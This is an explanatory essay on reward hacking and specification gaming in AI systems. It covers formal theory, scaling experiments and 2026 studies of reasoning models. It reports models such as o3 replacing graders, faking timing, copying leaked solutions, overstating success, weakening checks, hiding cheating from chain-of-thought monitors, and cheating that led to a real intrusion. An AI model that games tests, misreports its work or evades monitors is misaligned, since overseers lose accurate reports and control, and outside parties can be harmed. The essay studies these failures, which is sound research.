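If loopholes keep turning up in practice, one might hope to find a proxy that can't have any. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is nearly impossible under a strict definition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the total rewards that policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that:

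$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward and lower the other. If no pair of policies does this, the functions are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. Compare two policies:

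| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy favors the first policy and the owner is better off with the second, so the rewards are hackable.

Suppose the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because leaving out one room can at worst turn a real difference into a tie. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, which gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Its expected proxy reward is 0.5 and its expected true reward is 1.5, so the two rewards again rank the policies differently.

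The theorem generalizes this. Over all *stochastic* policies, meaning those that may choose at random, every proxy is hackable unless either the proxy or the true reward is constant, or both rank all policies in the same order. For example, a proxy equal to twice the true reward is unhackable because it preserves the ranking. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards.

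A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make a small change in those frequencies that raises one sum and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that this problem remains even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or among those that are nearly deterministic.

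The theorem partly supports the third premise, because it implies that repeatedly patching a reward will not make it safe to optimize in every possible way unless the patched reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen in practice.

The theorem shows only that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts strange policies that score poorly on the proxy but do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is not a realistic concern. The theorem also doesn't measure how much anyone would lose, so a proxy counts as hackable whether the loss is trivial or severe.

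Whether an unhackable proxy exists also depends on the range of policies. Any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This includes the set of all deterministic policies, at least in the finite worlds that the paper considers. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that with some care, people had so far usually avoided hacking.

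Repairing the reward looks more promising under a less strict definition of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than a reference policy. For example, a reference robot that cleans each room with a probability of one third cleans one room on average. A robot that maximizes the attic reward always cleans at least the attic, so it does no worse. The attic proxy is therefore not hackable under this definition, although it is under the strict one. The paper proves that its method of repairing rewards rules out hacking in this weaker sense.

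Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it. People who say "just fix it" have something close to this in mind. It requires a setting where failures do little harm and a check that catches them. Popov's team had both for the Lego arm, but GenProg's users lacked them for a while.

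## Whether exploits in games tell us about more capable AI systems

The agent in the boat race received pixels and a score. It had no general knowledge of what a race is, and its actions could not affect anything outside the game. A skeptic can therefore doubt the last two premises of the argument, that gaming persists or grows as systems become more capable and that it can end in catastrophe. A more capable system would presumably better understand what people want, so it might game less.

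Capability could push in either direction. Suppose a system finds a loophole in a fraction $f$ of its tasks and uses a fraction $u$ of the loopholes it finds. The share of tasks it games is:

$$r = f \times u$$

Greater capability should raise $f$, since a better problem solver finds more ways to score. Greater capability lowers $u$ only if training has made the system act on what people want as well as recognize it. The boat is no evidence about this, because an agent that responds only to its score will use any loophole it finds that raises the score, so its $u$ was bound to be close to 1.

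### Larger agents with the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of whether more capable agents exploit flaws in their rewards more. They used four simulations: self-driving cars in traffic; a policymaker setting COVID restrictions for a population modeled on Austin, Texas; a controller giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes; and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each simulation and a total of nine flawed proxies. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some substituted a different quantity for the one that mattered, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area. They trained agents on the proxies and then scored the agents on the true reward.

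They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest. As a check, they also varied how long they trained an agent, how precisely it could act and how well it could observe its surroundings. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the larger agents had switched to a different strategy.

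One of the abrupt shifts occurred in a highway-merging task. The true reward was for short commutes, and the proxy was average speed, which seems like a similar goal. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, slowing the other cars a little, while agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows why this earns a higher reward. Ten cars each have 1,000 meters to drive, and one of them is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 20 meters per second. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 meters per second, and it is still waiting when the simulation ends after 600 seconds.

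| | The ramp car merges | The ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (proxy) | 20 m/s | $(9 \times 25 + 0)/10 = 22.5$ m/s |
| Average commute (true objective) | 50 s | $(9 \times 40 + 600)/10 = 96$ s |

Speed and commute time diverge when a car stops, because its speed can't fall below zero but its commute time can keep growing. They agree as long as all the cars keep moving, and agents with small networks kept them moving. In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have approved the proxy. Tests on smaller agents would also have given little warning.

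The results are less uniform than the ramp example suggests, since four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the actual game, though some agents found a bug that let the plane sit still at the start. The failure in the COVID simulation is debatable. The larger agent imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did badly only on political cost, which the proxy left out.

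Pan and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more pronounced as developers spent more on training, "in the absence of countermeasures". Their experiment supports this prediction for $f$. But a larger network in the traffic simulation is only a better controller for a simulated car. It has no more information than the smaller one about why people drive to work, so the experiment didn't resolve the skeptic's doubt about understanding.

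### Language models that can describe the task

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can describe what a user wants, so researchers can use them to test that doubt. Developers now train many of these models by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems that a computer can grade. The resulting *reasoning models* write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Since late 2024, researchers have published many cases in which such models gamed a test.

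METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early and detailed account of exploits by more capable systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates new AI models, took most of its examples from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead looked up the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the grader with a version that always gave a perfect score.

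How often o3 reward hacked varied widely from task to task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, HCAST. On another set, RE-Bench, the rate was about 30 percent, more than 43 times as high, and on one RE-Bench task it occurred in every run. METR suggested that this may be because the model can read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. These numbers are rough, because METR searched the two sets in different ways and thought it might have missed many cases. Still, the differences are large enough that a rate of cheating for o3 means little unless the task is named.

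METR also tried simply telling the model not to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results for one task. Without any extra instruction, o3 planned to reward hack in 80 percent of runs. The figure was also 80 percent when METR asked it not to cheat, 70 percent when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so the standard error of the first figure is:

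$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

None of these instructions clearly made a difference, given an uncertainty of 9 percentage points. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. It added that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

OpenAI's researchers had found the same behavior during training and published a paper about it in March 2025. Rogero quotes chains of thought from the paper in which a model looks for a way to pass the tests without doing the work and writes, "Let's hack." According to METR and Rogero, OpenAI also found that having a second model read the chain of thought and penalize any cheating it found could teach the first model to keep cheating in ways the second was less likely to detect.

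### What raises the rate and what lowers it

METR's examples came mostly from one model and a few programming tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a more varied test with eight settings, five of which don't involve programming. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The model learns that the grader only checks whether every answer exists and has the right format. It games the test if it invents an answer and doesn't mention the empty file. In another, a model that sells software can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count.

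A third setting measures something subtler. The model works in customer service and must give each customer a link for rating the conversation. Some customers are friendly and others are hostile. The rate of gaming is the difference between how often it withholds the link from each group, or zero if the difference is negative:

$$\max\big(0,\; P(\text{no link} \mid \text{hostile}) - P(\text{no link} \mid \text{friendly})\big)$$

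A model that withholds the link from 30 percent of hostile customers and 10 percent of friendly ones gets a rate of 20 percent, which no single conversation would show.

Every model gamed at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 gamed most often, and two of Anthropic's Claude models least often. Some settings are open to dispute. In one, the researchers tell the model that the grader gives the most points for a particular wrong answer, and a model that picks this answer may believe it is doing as asked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that some settings may be ambiguous in this way, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed, so the intended behavior can't have been very hard to work out.

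To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, mainly through reinforcement learning. The second model gamed specifications more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a 170 percent increase would take a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in settings without programming and 301 percent in settings with it. The models had practiced on programming problems during training and may have learned to exploit the graders there.

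Part of this increase reflects ability, because the earlier models got stuck in some of the more complicated settings and never reached the point where they could cheat. The experiment therefore mixes a rise in $f$ with a possible rise in $u$, and both would make trained models game more.

Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could test this way gamed more overall with high reasoning than with low, but for half of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed less with high reasoning in at least one test environment. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. If gaming required a long, deliberate plan, more reasoning would probably have increased it more consistently.

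The researchers also tried two countermeasures. When they let models skip an impossible task, gaming in the setting with the empty file fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7 percent. Allowing models to skip helped less with programming problems that contained a wrong test, and some models didn't improve overall. Forbidding the specific exploit almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting and reduced it for nearly every model, but it also worked less well for programming. A company normally can't forbid exploits this precisely, because it would have to know every one in advance.

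*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned DeepMind's gridworlds, a set of toy games, into text so that language models could play them. Leading models exploited flaws in several of the games without any training on them. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a strategy that earned some reward before they tried the safe one. In one game, models that seemed safe had misunderstood the rules. Researchers who test only the final behavior could mistake such confusion for good values.

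### Results from the second half of 2026

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the rate of reward hacking has changed over successive models. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, used language models to judge whether 3,810 passing attempts at such tests were legitimate. The judges could call a pass reward hacking only if they had evidence of how the model had cheated, that it had done so deliberately and that the cheating bore on the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real projects, where the solution was often still available in a project's recorded history.

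| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 12 of 49 tasks (24%) | Fable 5: 36 of 49 (73%) | Fable 5.1: 4 of 36 (11%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2 of 104 tasks (2%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 71 of 104 (68%) | GPT-6 Astra: 0 of 96 |

These rates are shares of the tasks a model passed, not of all the tasks it attempted, and the rates on another programming test were much lower. The fall in the last column is the strongest recent evidence against the idea that gaming simply grows with capability. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain little of the fall, since on the 36 tasks that both Anthropic models passed, the rate was 67 percent for Fable 5 and 11 percent for Fable 5.1.

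The formula from the beginning of this section shows how the rate of gaming can rise and then fall while models keep improving. Suppose a model's chance of finding a loophole rises from 5 to 90 percent, and it consistently uses 80 percent of the loopholes it finds. The share of tasks it games then rises from 4 to 72 percent. If its developer then trains it to use only 10 percent of the loopholes it finds, that share falls to 9 percent, although the model is as good at finding loopholes as before.

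Luo and colleagues don't attribute the later models' lower rate of cheating to better training. The groups of runs they compared differed in access to the internet and to project histories, so the later models may have had fewer loopholes available. METR (2026) had already raised another possibility in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating seems less likely on SWE-Bench Pro, since copying a solution from a project's history leaves a trace in the commands that the model runs, but it is harder to rule out for subtler kinds of cheating.

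Other comparisons give mixed results on whether more capable models game specifications more often. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third, SpecBench, in which they did so less often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's acknowledgment that the results are mixed is credible because the institute campaigns on the danger of AI and would have had reason to prefer a simple upward trend. Rogero is more confident that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

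Task difficulty may influence cheating more than model capability does. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, after removing the answers and cutting off internet access. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They did so much more on the hardest tasks than on the easier ones. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behavior, and counted some actions that an engineer might have honest reasons for, such as listing the installed software. The results therefore help show when models cheat, but don't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

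Gui calls the behavior a "learned shortcut", "not a sign of intelligence", and says models acquire it when developers train them in environments with leaked answers. If this is right, developers could reduce gaming by removing the leaked answers. But people also give more capable models harder tasks, so even a model that cheats only when stuck would still have occasion to cheat.

The newest results on countermeasures range from very encouraging to poor. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), researchers gave eight models a written policy and a way to report that a task was defective. Reward hacking fell from 23.6 to 5.3 percent overall, and to zero in every model except Google's two Gemini models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) covers programming problems whose tests no honest solution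 can pass. A prompt stating the rules a model should follow alone reduced reward hacking to 2 percent.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), by contrast, planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and 57.1 percent of judgments classified the submitted solution as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced this share by only about 6 percentage points. The shortcuts included data that appeared in both the training and test sets, which can be hard to distinguish from a useful pattern. Instructions may work best when a model can easily recognize the exploit and has an acceptable alternative, such as reporting the defect, but a general warning does not identify the exploit or offer an alternative.

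### What is new in kind

The boat found its loop by trial and error in a single game, but a language model can cheat on a test it has never encountered before. METR pointed out that its evaluations gave the models no reward for their scores, so they must have learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to the evaluations.

These models can also tell that they are doing something unwanted. After o3 planned the exploit for the graphics chip, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so it doesn't always recognize a hack. A judgment made afterwards also doesn't prove that the model considered the user's intention while planning. But the chains of thought from OpenAI's training runs show models looking for ways around the tests before using them. METR concluded that a lack of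 understanding could explain the boat's behavior but not o3's.

This makes the skeptic's reply much less reassuring. A system can evidently understand what people want and still exploit a test, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes.

Exploits now also have consequences outside simulated games. One is that evaluators can no longer be sure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when counting it as success, and considered neither figure reliable.

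Ordinary users encounter the problem too. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined records of people's programming sessions with AI agents and found that models often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2 percent of sessions, this behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences.

Some models have acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction or submitted something it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found "minimal real-world impact". Working around a restriction to complete a task is close to specification gaming, though not all of these cases are clearly examples of it.

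A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' attempts to cheat on the test as "a primary driver" of the intrusion.

### The steps that no example shows

The intrusion at Hugging Face did real harm to an outside company, so skeptics can no longer say that specification gaming stays inside the simulator. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to keep going despite people's efforts to stop it and be capable of damage they couldn't recover from. OpenAI's security staff noticed and stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, though only after it had gone on for days. METR judged in June 2026 that insufficient capability, more than good alignment, kept the models of the time from causing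 a catastrophic loss of control.

Cheating on a test also doesn't show that a system would resist being switched off. Bostrom's argument requires a system that pursues its goal over a long period and treats human interference as an obstacle to it. A model that takes an answer from a grader may have no goal that lasts beyond the task. Researchers usually study resistance to shutdown in separate experiments on deception and self-preservation, so evidence of cheating isn't automatically evidence that a system would resist shutdown.

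*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. The reviewers assessed whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. None of the studies did well on the last of these. The reviewers rated the evidence for reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster.

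Several of the reviewers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about AI risk, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which would favor striking results. Both factors would probably raise the rating, yet the reviewers still rated the evidence weak. But the review covers only models released by mid-2025, so it excludes the intrusion and all other evidence from 2026. Uuk and colleagues add that nobody can responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous behavior, so the evidence might remain weak even if the danger were real.

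METR's 2025 report suggests two less direct ways that gaming could lead to disaster. The first involves safety research, much of which companies hope to have AI systems do. Safety research is harder to score than research that makes AI more capable, where a program can measure whether a model runs faster or predicts better. If models exploit poorly measured tasks, they could speed up capabilities research while producing safety results that only look good.

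The second route is through training, which may favor models with worse values because a model that games its tests gets more reward than one that attempts the work honestly and fails. Rogero cites an experiment at Anthropic in which models that had learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, apparently because they then no longer learned it as a form of disobedience. The experiment is evidence that learning to game tests can lead to worse behavior and that developers can sometimes prevent this, though Rogero notes that the remedy has gaps.

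### What people predicted from the clips

Amodei's main assumption in 2016 was that small failures in existing systems had something in common with serious failures in later ones, and it has held up well. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion includes the boat-race clip as a decade-old example of the same kind of behavior. Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as a remedy for the boat's behavior, and they were right to warn that it would have shortcomings of its own.

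AI systems have also started tampering with their rewards. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues considered this mostly beyond the agents of the time, but six years later o3 was replacing the program that graded it.

Pan and colleagues predicted that gaming would get worse, and it did for several generations of models, at least on SWE-Bench Pro. The recent decline is consistent with their prediction because of the condition they attached to it. It is less clear whether the abrupt shifts they reported have an equivalent in language models. The rate of gaming by OpenAI's models rose steeply, but over several releases and under differing test conditions.

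The clips were most misleading about why a capable system would game its objective. Some language models plan exploits in plain English even though they have a good deal of common sense. The boat and the evolved creatures instead suggest a machine that takes its instructions literally because it doesn't understand what people meant, so people who generalized from them could expect the problem to fade once machines acquired common sense.

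## Whether the examples trivialized the problem

Someone can accept that the clips show a real problem and still think they did harm by making it look less serious or easier to fix than it is. The clips are funny, so the worry behind them may look like a joke. They show machines doing dumb things, so AI may look too stupid to be dangerous. Nearly all of them involve a badly written reward or fitness function, so people may think that writing better functions would solve the whole problem.

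### The examples are funny

The people who published the clips knew they could seem trivial. OpenAI called the boat's behavior "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game", but added that it violates the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable.

DeepMind's 2020 post describes a simulated robot that had to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues conceded that exploits of simulator bugs may seem amusing but irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs. They answered that the underlying problem was the designer's false assumption about the agent's surroundings, rather than the bug itself. The designer had probably made that assumption without noticing, and the agent exploited it. The designers of a system that manages real traffic might likewise assume that the routing software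 has no security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent might find one.

In 2020 a skeptic could fairly say that this scenario was very different from a sliding robot. It has looked much less far-fetched since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test.

Krakovna thought her list spread largely because it was fun. That is probably true, but the complaint is about what people concluded from the examples, and a widely shared clip can leave most of its viewers less worried than before.

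Humor also affects which examples people show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes how researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a program to summarize news articles, rewarding it according to ROUGE, an automatic measure of how closely a summary matches a reference text. The program got the highest ROUGE score of the models they compared, but its summaries broke down into sentence fragments, so they chose a different model. A news summarizer is much closer to a commercial product than a boat race is. But when Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, looked for a video of a misspecified reward, the boat was the most compelling one he could find, and he noted that others had used it in several presentations.

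The clips were also harmless because the agents of 2016 could do little outside a game, and nobody would have let one cause real damage to make a point. People who laugh at the boat are right that its failure was harmless, and are mistaken only if they assume that later failures will be harmless too.

### The examples make AI look stupid

Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes a humorous blog about AI, used many of the same cases to make a different point. In her 2019 TED talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, she contrasted real AI with the rebellious machines in films. She said real AI is "not nearly smart enough" to rebel, since it has roughly the computing power of an earthworm or at most a honeybee. One of her examples is a tower that reaches its destination by falling over, much like Sims's creatures. In another, David Ha had to strictly limit how big an AI could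 make a robot's legs to stop it from reaching the end of an obstacle course without walking properly.

Shane described the danger in two ways. In the talk, she said that AI won't rebel but will "do exactly what we ask it to do". This agrees with the argument for AI risk, since Bostrom's paperclip maximizer also does exactly what someone asked. In an extract from her book, however, she wrote that the danger is "not that it's too smart but that it's not smart enough". If these failures come from a lack of intelligence, they should become rarer as AI gets smarter, which contradicts the argument's premise that the problem persists or grows.

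Shane was describing the AI of 2019 and may not have meant this as a forecast. It would have been a poor one, because OpenAI's o3 planned an exploit that it could recognize as unwanted. In a later interview with Shane, Scientific American wrote that the systems on her blog had gone from "endearingly bumbling" to "surprisingly coherent", though they were still sometimes badly wrong.

Irpan's 2018 essay used the boat and the Lego arm as evidence that deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) "doesn't really work yet". One of the best agents for Atari games needed about 83 hours of play to match human performance, while most people pick up such a game within minutes. Irpan also thought that people who collect exploits were looking at a less common kind of failure, writing that "reward hacking is the exception" and that agents far more often get stuck on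 a poor strategy.

Irpan's example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward quickly. In one training run, it learned to move forward on its back. Irpan guessed that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that a burst of force produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was flipping over every time, learning to wriggle forward on its back was easier than learning to get up and run.

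HalfCheetah on its back looks just as silly as the boat, but it is a different kind of failure. Running would have earned the robot more reward, so the reward was fine and the agent was bad at earning it. The philosopher Leonard Dung explains the difference with a chess program in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023). He points out that a program that loses to mediocre opponents is trying to win but isn't good enough, which doesn't make it *misaligned*. A misaligned program has goals its designers don't want. HalfCheetah is like the weak chess program, but the boat isn't, because it was better than human players at what its score rewarded.

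Some behavior that looks stupid is in fact the best way to earn the reward. One of Irpan's coworkers was training an agent to navigate a room, and it learned to walk out of bounds, which ended the attempt immediately. To see why, suppose that the agent loses 1 point per step and gets 10 points for reaching a goal 30 steps away, while the exit is one step away:

$$\text{reaching the goal} = 10 - 30 = -20, \qquad \text{leaving} = -1$$

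Anyone watching would see a robot too dumb to stay in the room, but no strategy that reaches the goal would score as well.

Irpan's reading of the examples differs from the risk argument mainly in emphasis. If exploits were rare compared with ordinary failures, a list of exploits made the agents of the time look more cunning than they were. But Irpan was describing the algorithms of 2018, which he expected to improve. Two years later, Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. Better algorithms don't necessarily mean fewer exploits. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Anyone reassured by the agents' incompetence was relying on something that researchers were working hard to eliminate.

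Irpan had used the clips as evidence that agents were feeble, but he later worried about the same underlying problem in stronger ones. Irpan (2024) announced that he was moving to DeepMind's safety team. The first reason he gave for why safety matters was that a system can easily end up optimizing something other than its designer's objective, because a proxy is easier to optimize or because the real objective is hard to describe. People deal with this by closely watching what a model does, but he doubted that this would work for superhuman systems or for systems that produce millions of items per second. He put the chance that AI will "wreck everything" at around 2 percent, which he thought was high enough to take seriously. He was not a typical skeptic, though, since he had been interested in effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, from about 2015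 to 2018.

Some people who work on AI risk also object to the picture of AI as a stupid machine. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that people get fixated on AI systems that don't grasp what humans value, such as a household robot that cooks the family cat because there is no ham in the fridge. She called this worry "quite overrated". She thought understanding what people want was no harder than understanding physics or programming, so she expected AI systems to do it perfectly well. She worried more about systems that understand people well enough to seem trustworthy while sometimes deceiving them.

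Cotra didn't blame the clips for this misconception, but they can easily encourage it.

### The examples reduce the problem to bad reward functions

I think this is the strongest of the three complaints. The boat, the tower and the Lego arm are all explained by a wrong reward or fitness function. The Broadview Press case study analyzes the boat under the heading "Objectives Axis". That heading fits the boat, but a student who has seen only cases like this might expect a system trained on the right reward to have the right goal.

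A system can pursue the wrong goal in new situations even if its training reward was correct. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else. The reward was correct because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin.

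During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward could not have prevented this. Let $R$ be the actual reward, 10 points for getting the coin, and let $R'$ be an imaginary reward that gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. Since the coin was always at that end during training, the two rewards agree on every attempt $\tau$ the agent could make there:

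$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$$

An agent that pursues the coin and one that only heads right therefore earn the same reward in training. The result of training depends on which behavior is easier to learn, and heading right was apparently easier. The agents' rewards differ only when the coin is moved. If it sits on a ledge halfway through the level, the first agent gets 10 points, while the second runs past it and gets none.

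The agent sometimes gets the coin. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got it in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The coin is often on the way, so picking it up is weak evidence of the agent's goal.

The problem was also easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. A rough calculation shows how small an incentive this was. Suppose an agent that only runs right picks up a randomly placed coin by luck 55 percent of the time, and an agent that seeks the coin always gets it. The average cost per level of ignoring the coin is then:

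$$0.02 \times 0.45 \times 10 = 0.09\ \text{points}$$

That is less than 1 percent of the available reward. The reply that designers can fix the problem applies here too, but they have to fix the training levels instead of the reward and know what to vary. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In training, the color and the shape had always appeared together, and a designer might never have thought to separate them.

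Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent can use its skills to do something very bad. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that another team had trained to visit colored spheres in the right order. The agent could learn the order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it competently followed that partner. It kept losing points, although it could see the penalties, and did worse than if it had stood still.

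| Failure | Was the reward right? | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Yes | The agent does badly at everything it might be trying to do | HalfCheetah on its back |
| Specification gaming | No | The agent earns the reward but misses the designer's intention | The boat race |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | The agent skillfully pursues a different goal in a new situation | CoinRun |
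| Strategic deception | Either | The system behaves well until it can get away with something else | Cotra's proposed demonstration |

A reward exploit can illustrate only the second row. It also can't illustrate the enormous harm an AI might do by faithfully serving malicious designers, which Dung treats as a separate problem from alignment.

The people who circulated the clips can reply that they never said bad rewards were the whole problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five problems, two of which arise even when the objective is right. DeepMind's 2020 post also used "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment, so by its definition the designers of the CoinRun levels made a specification error. Krakovna, who keeps the best-known list of exploits, and three of her co-authors on that post later worked with Shah on the 2022 paper, which treats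 goal misgeneralization as a separate problem that arises even when the specification is correct.

Still, the clips publicized specification gaming well before goal misgeneralization, another part of the problem, got much attention. About five years after the boat race, Langosco and colleagues wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. I doubt the clips caused this delay, since theorists had already described goal misgeneralization and it is harder to demonstrate.

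People who think only about rewards can also propose incomplete solutions. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes an example from Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards that adapt to user feedback. In the example, a system asked to "improve my fitness" builds its reward from heart rate, sleep and step counts. Feedback could correct a bad reward, but a user watching the training in CoinRun would have been satisfied throughout, because the agent was getting the coin.

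Goal misgeneralization doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, either. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, told Wiblin in 2026 that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Dung calls misalignment the default outcome of building AI with machine learning, but counts offensive chatbots and game agents that hack their rewards as misaligned. That claim is compatible with Shah's, which was about catastrophe.

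### What a more serious demonstration would need

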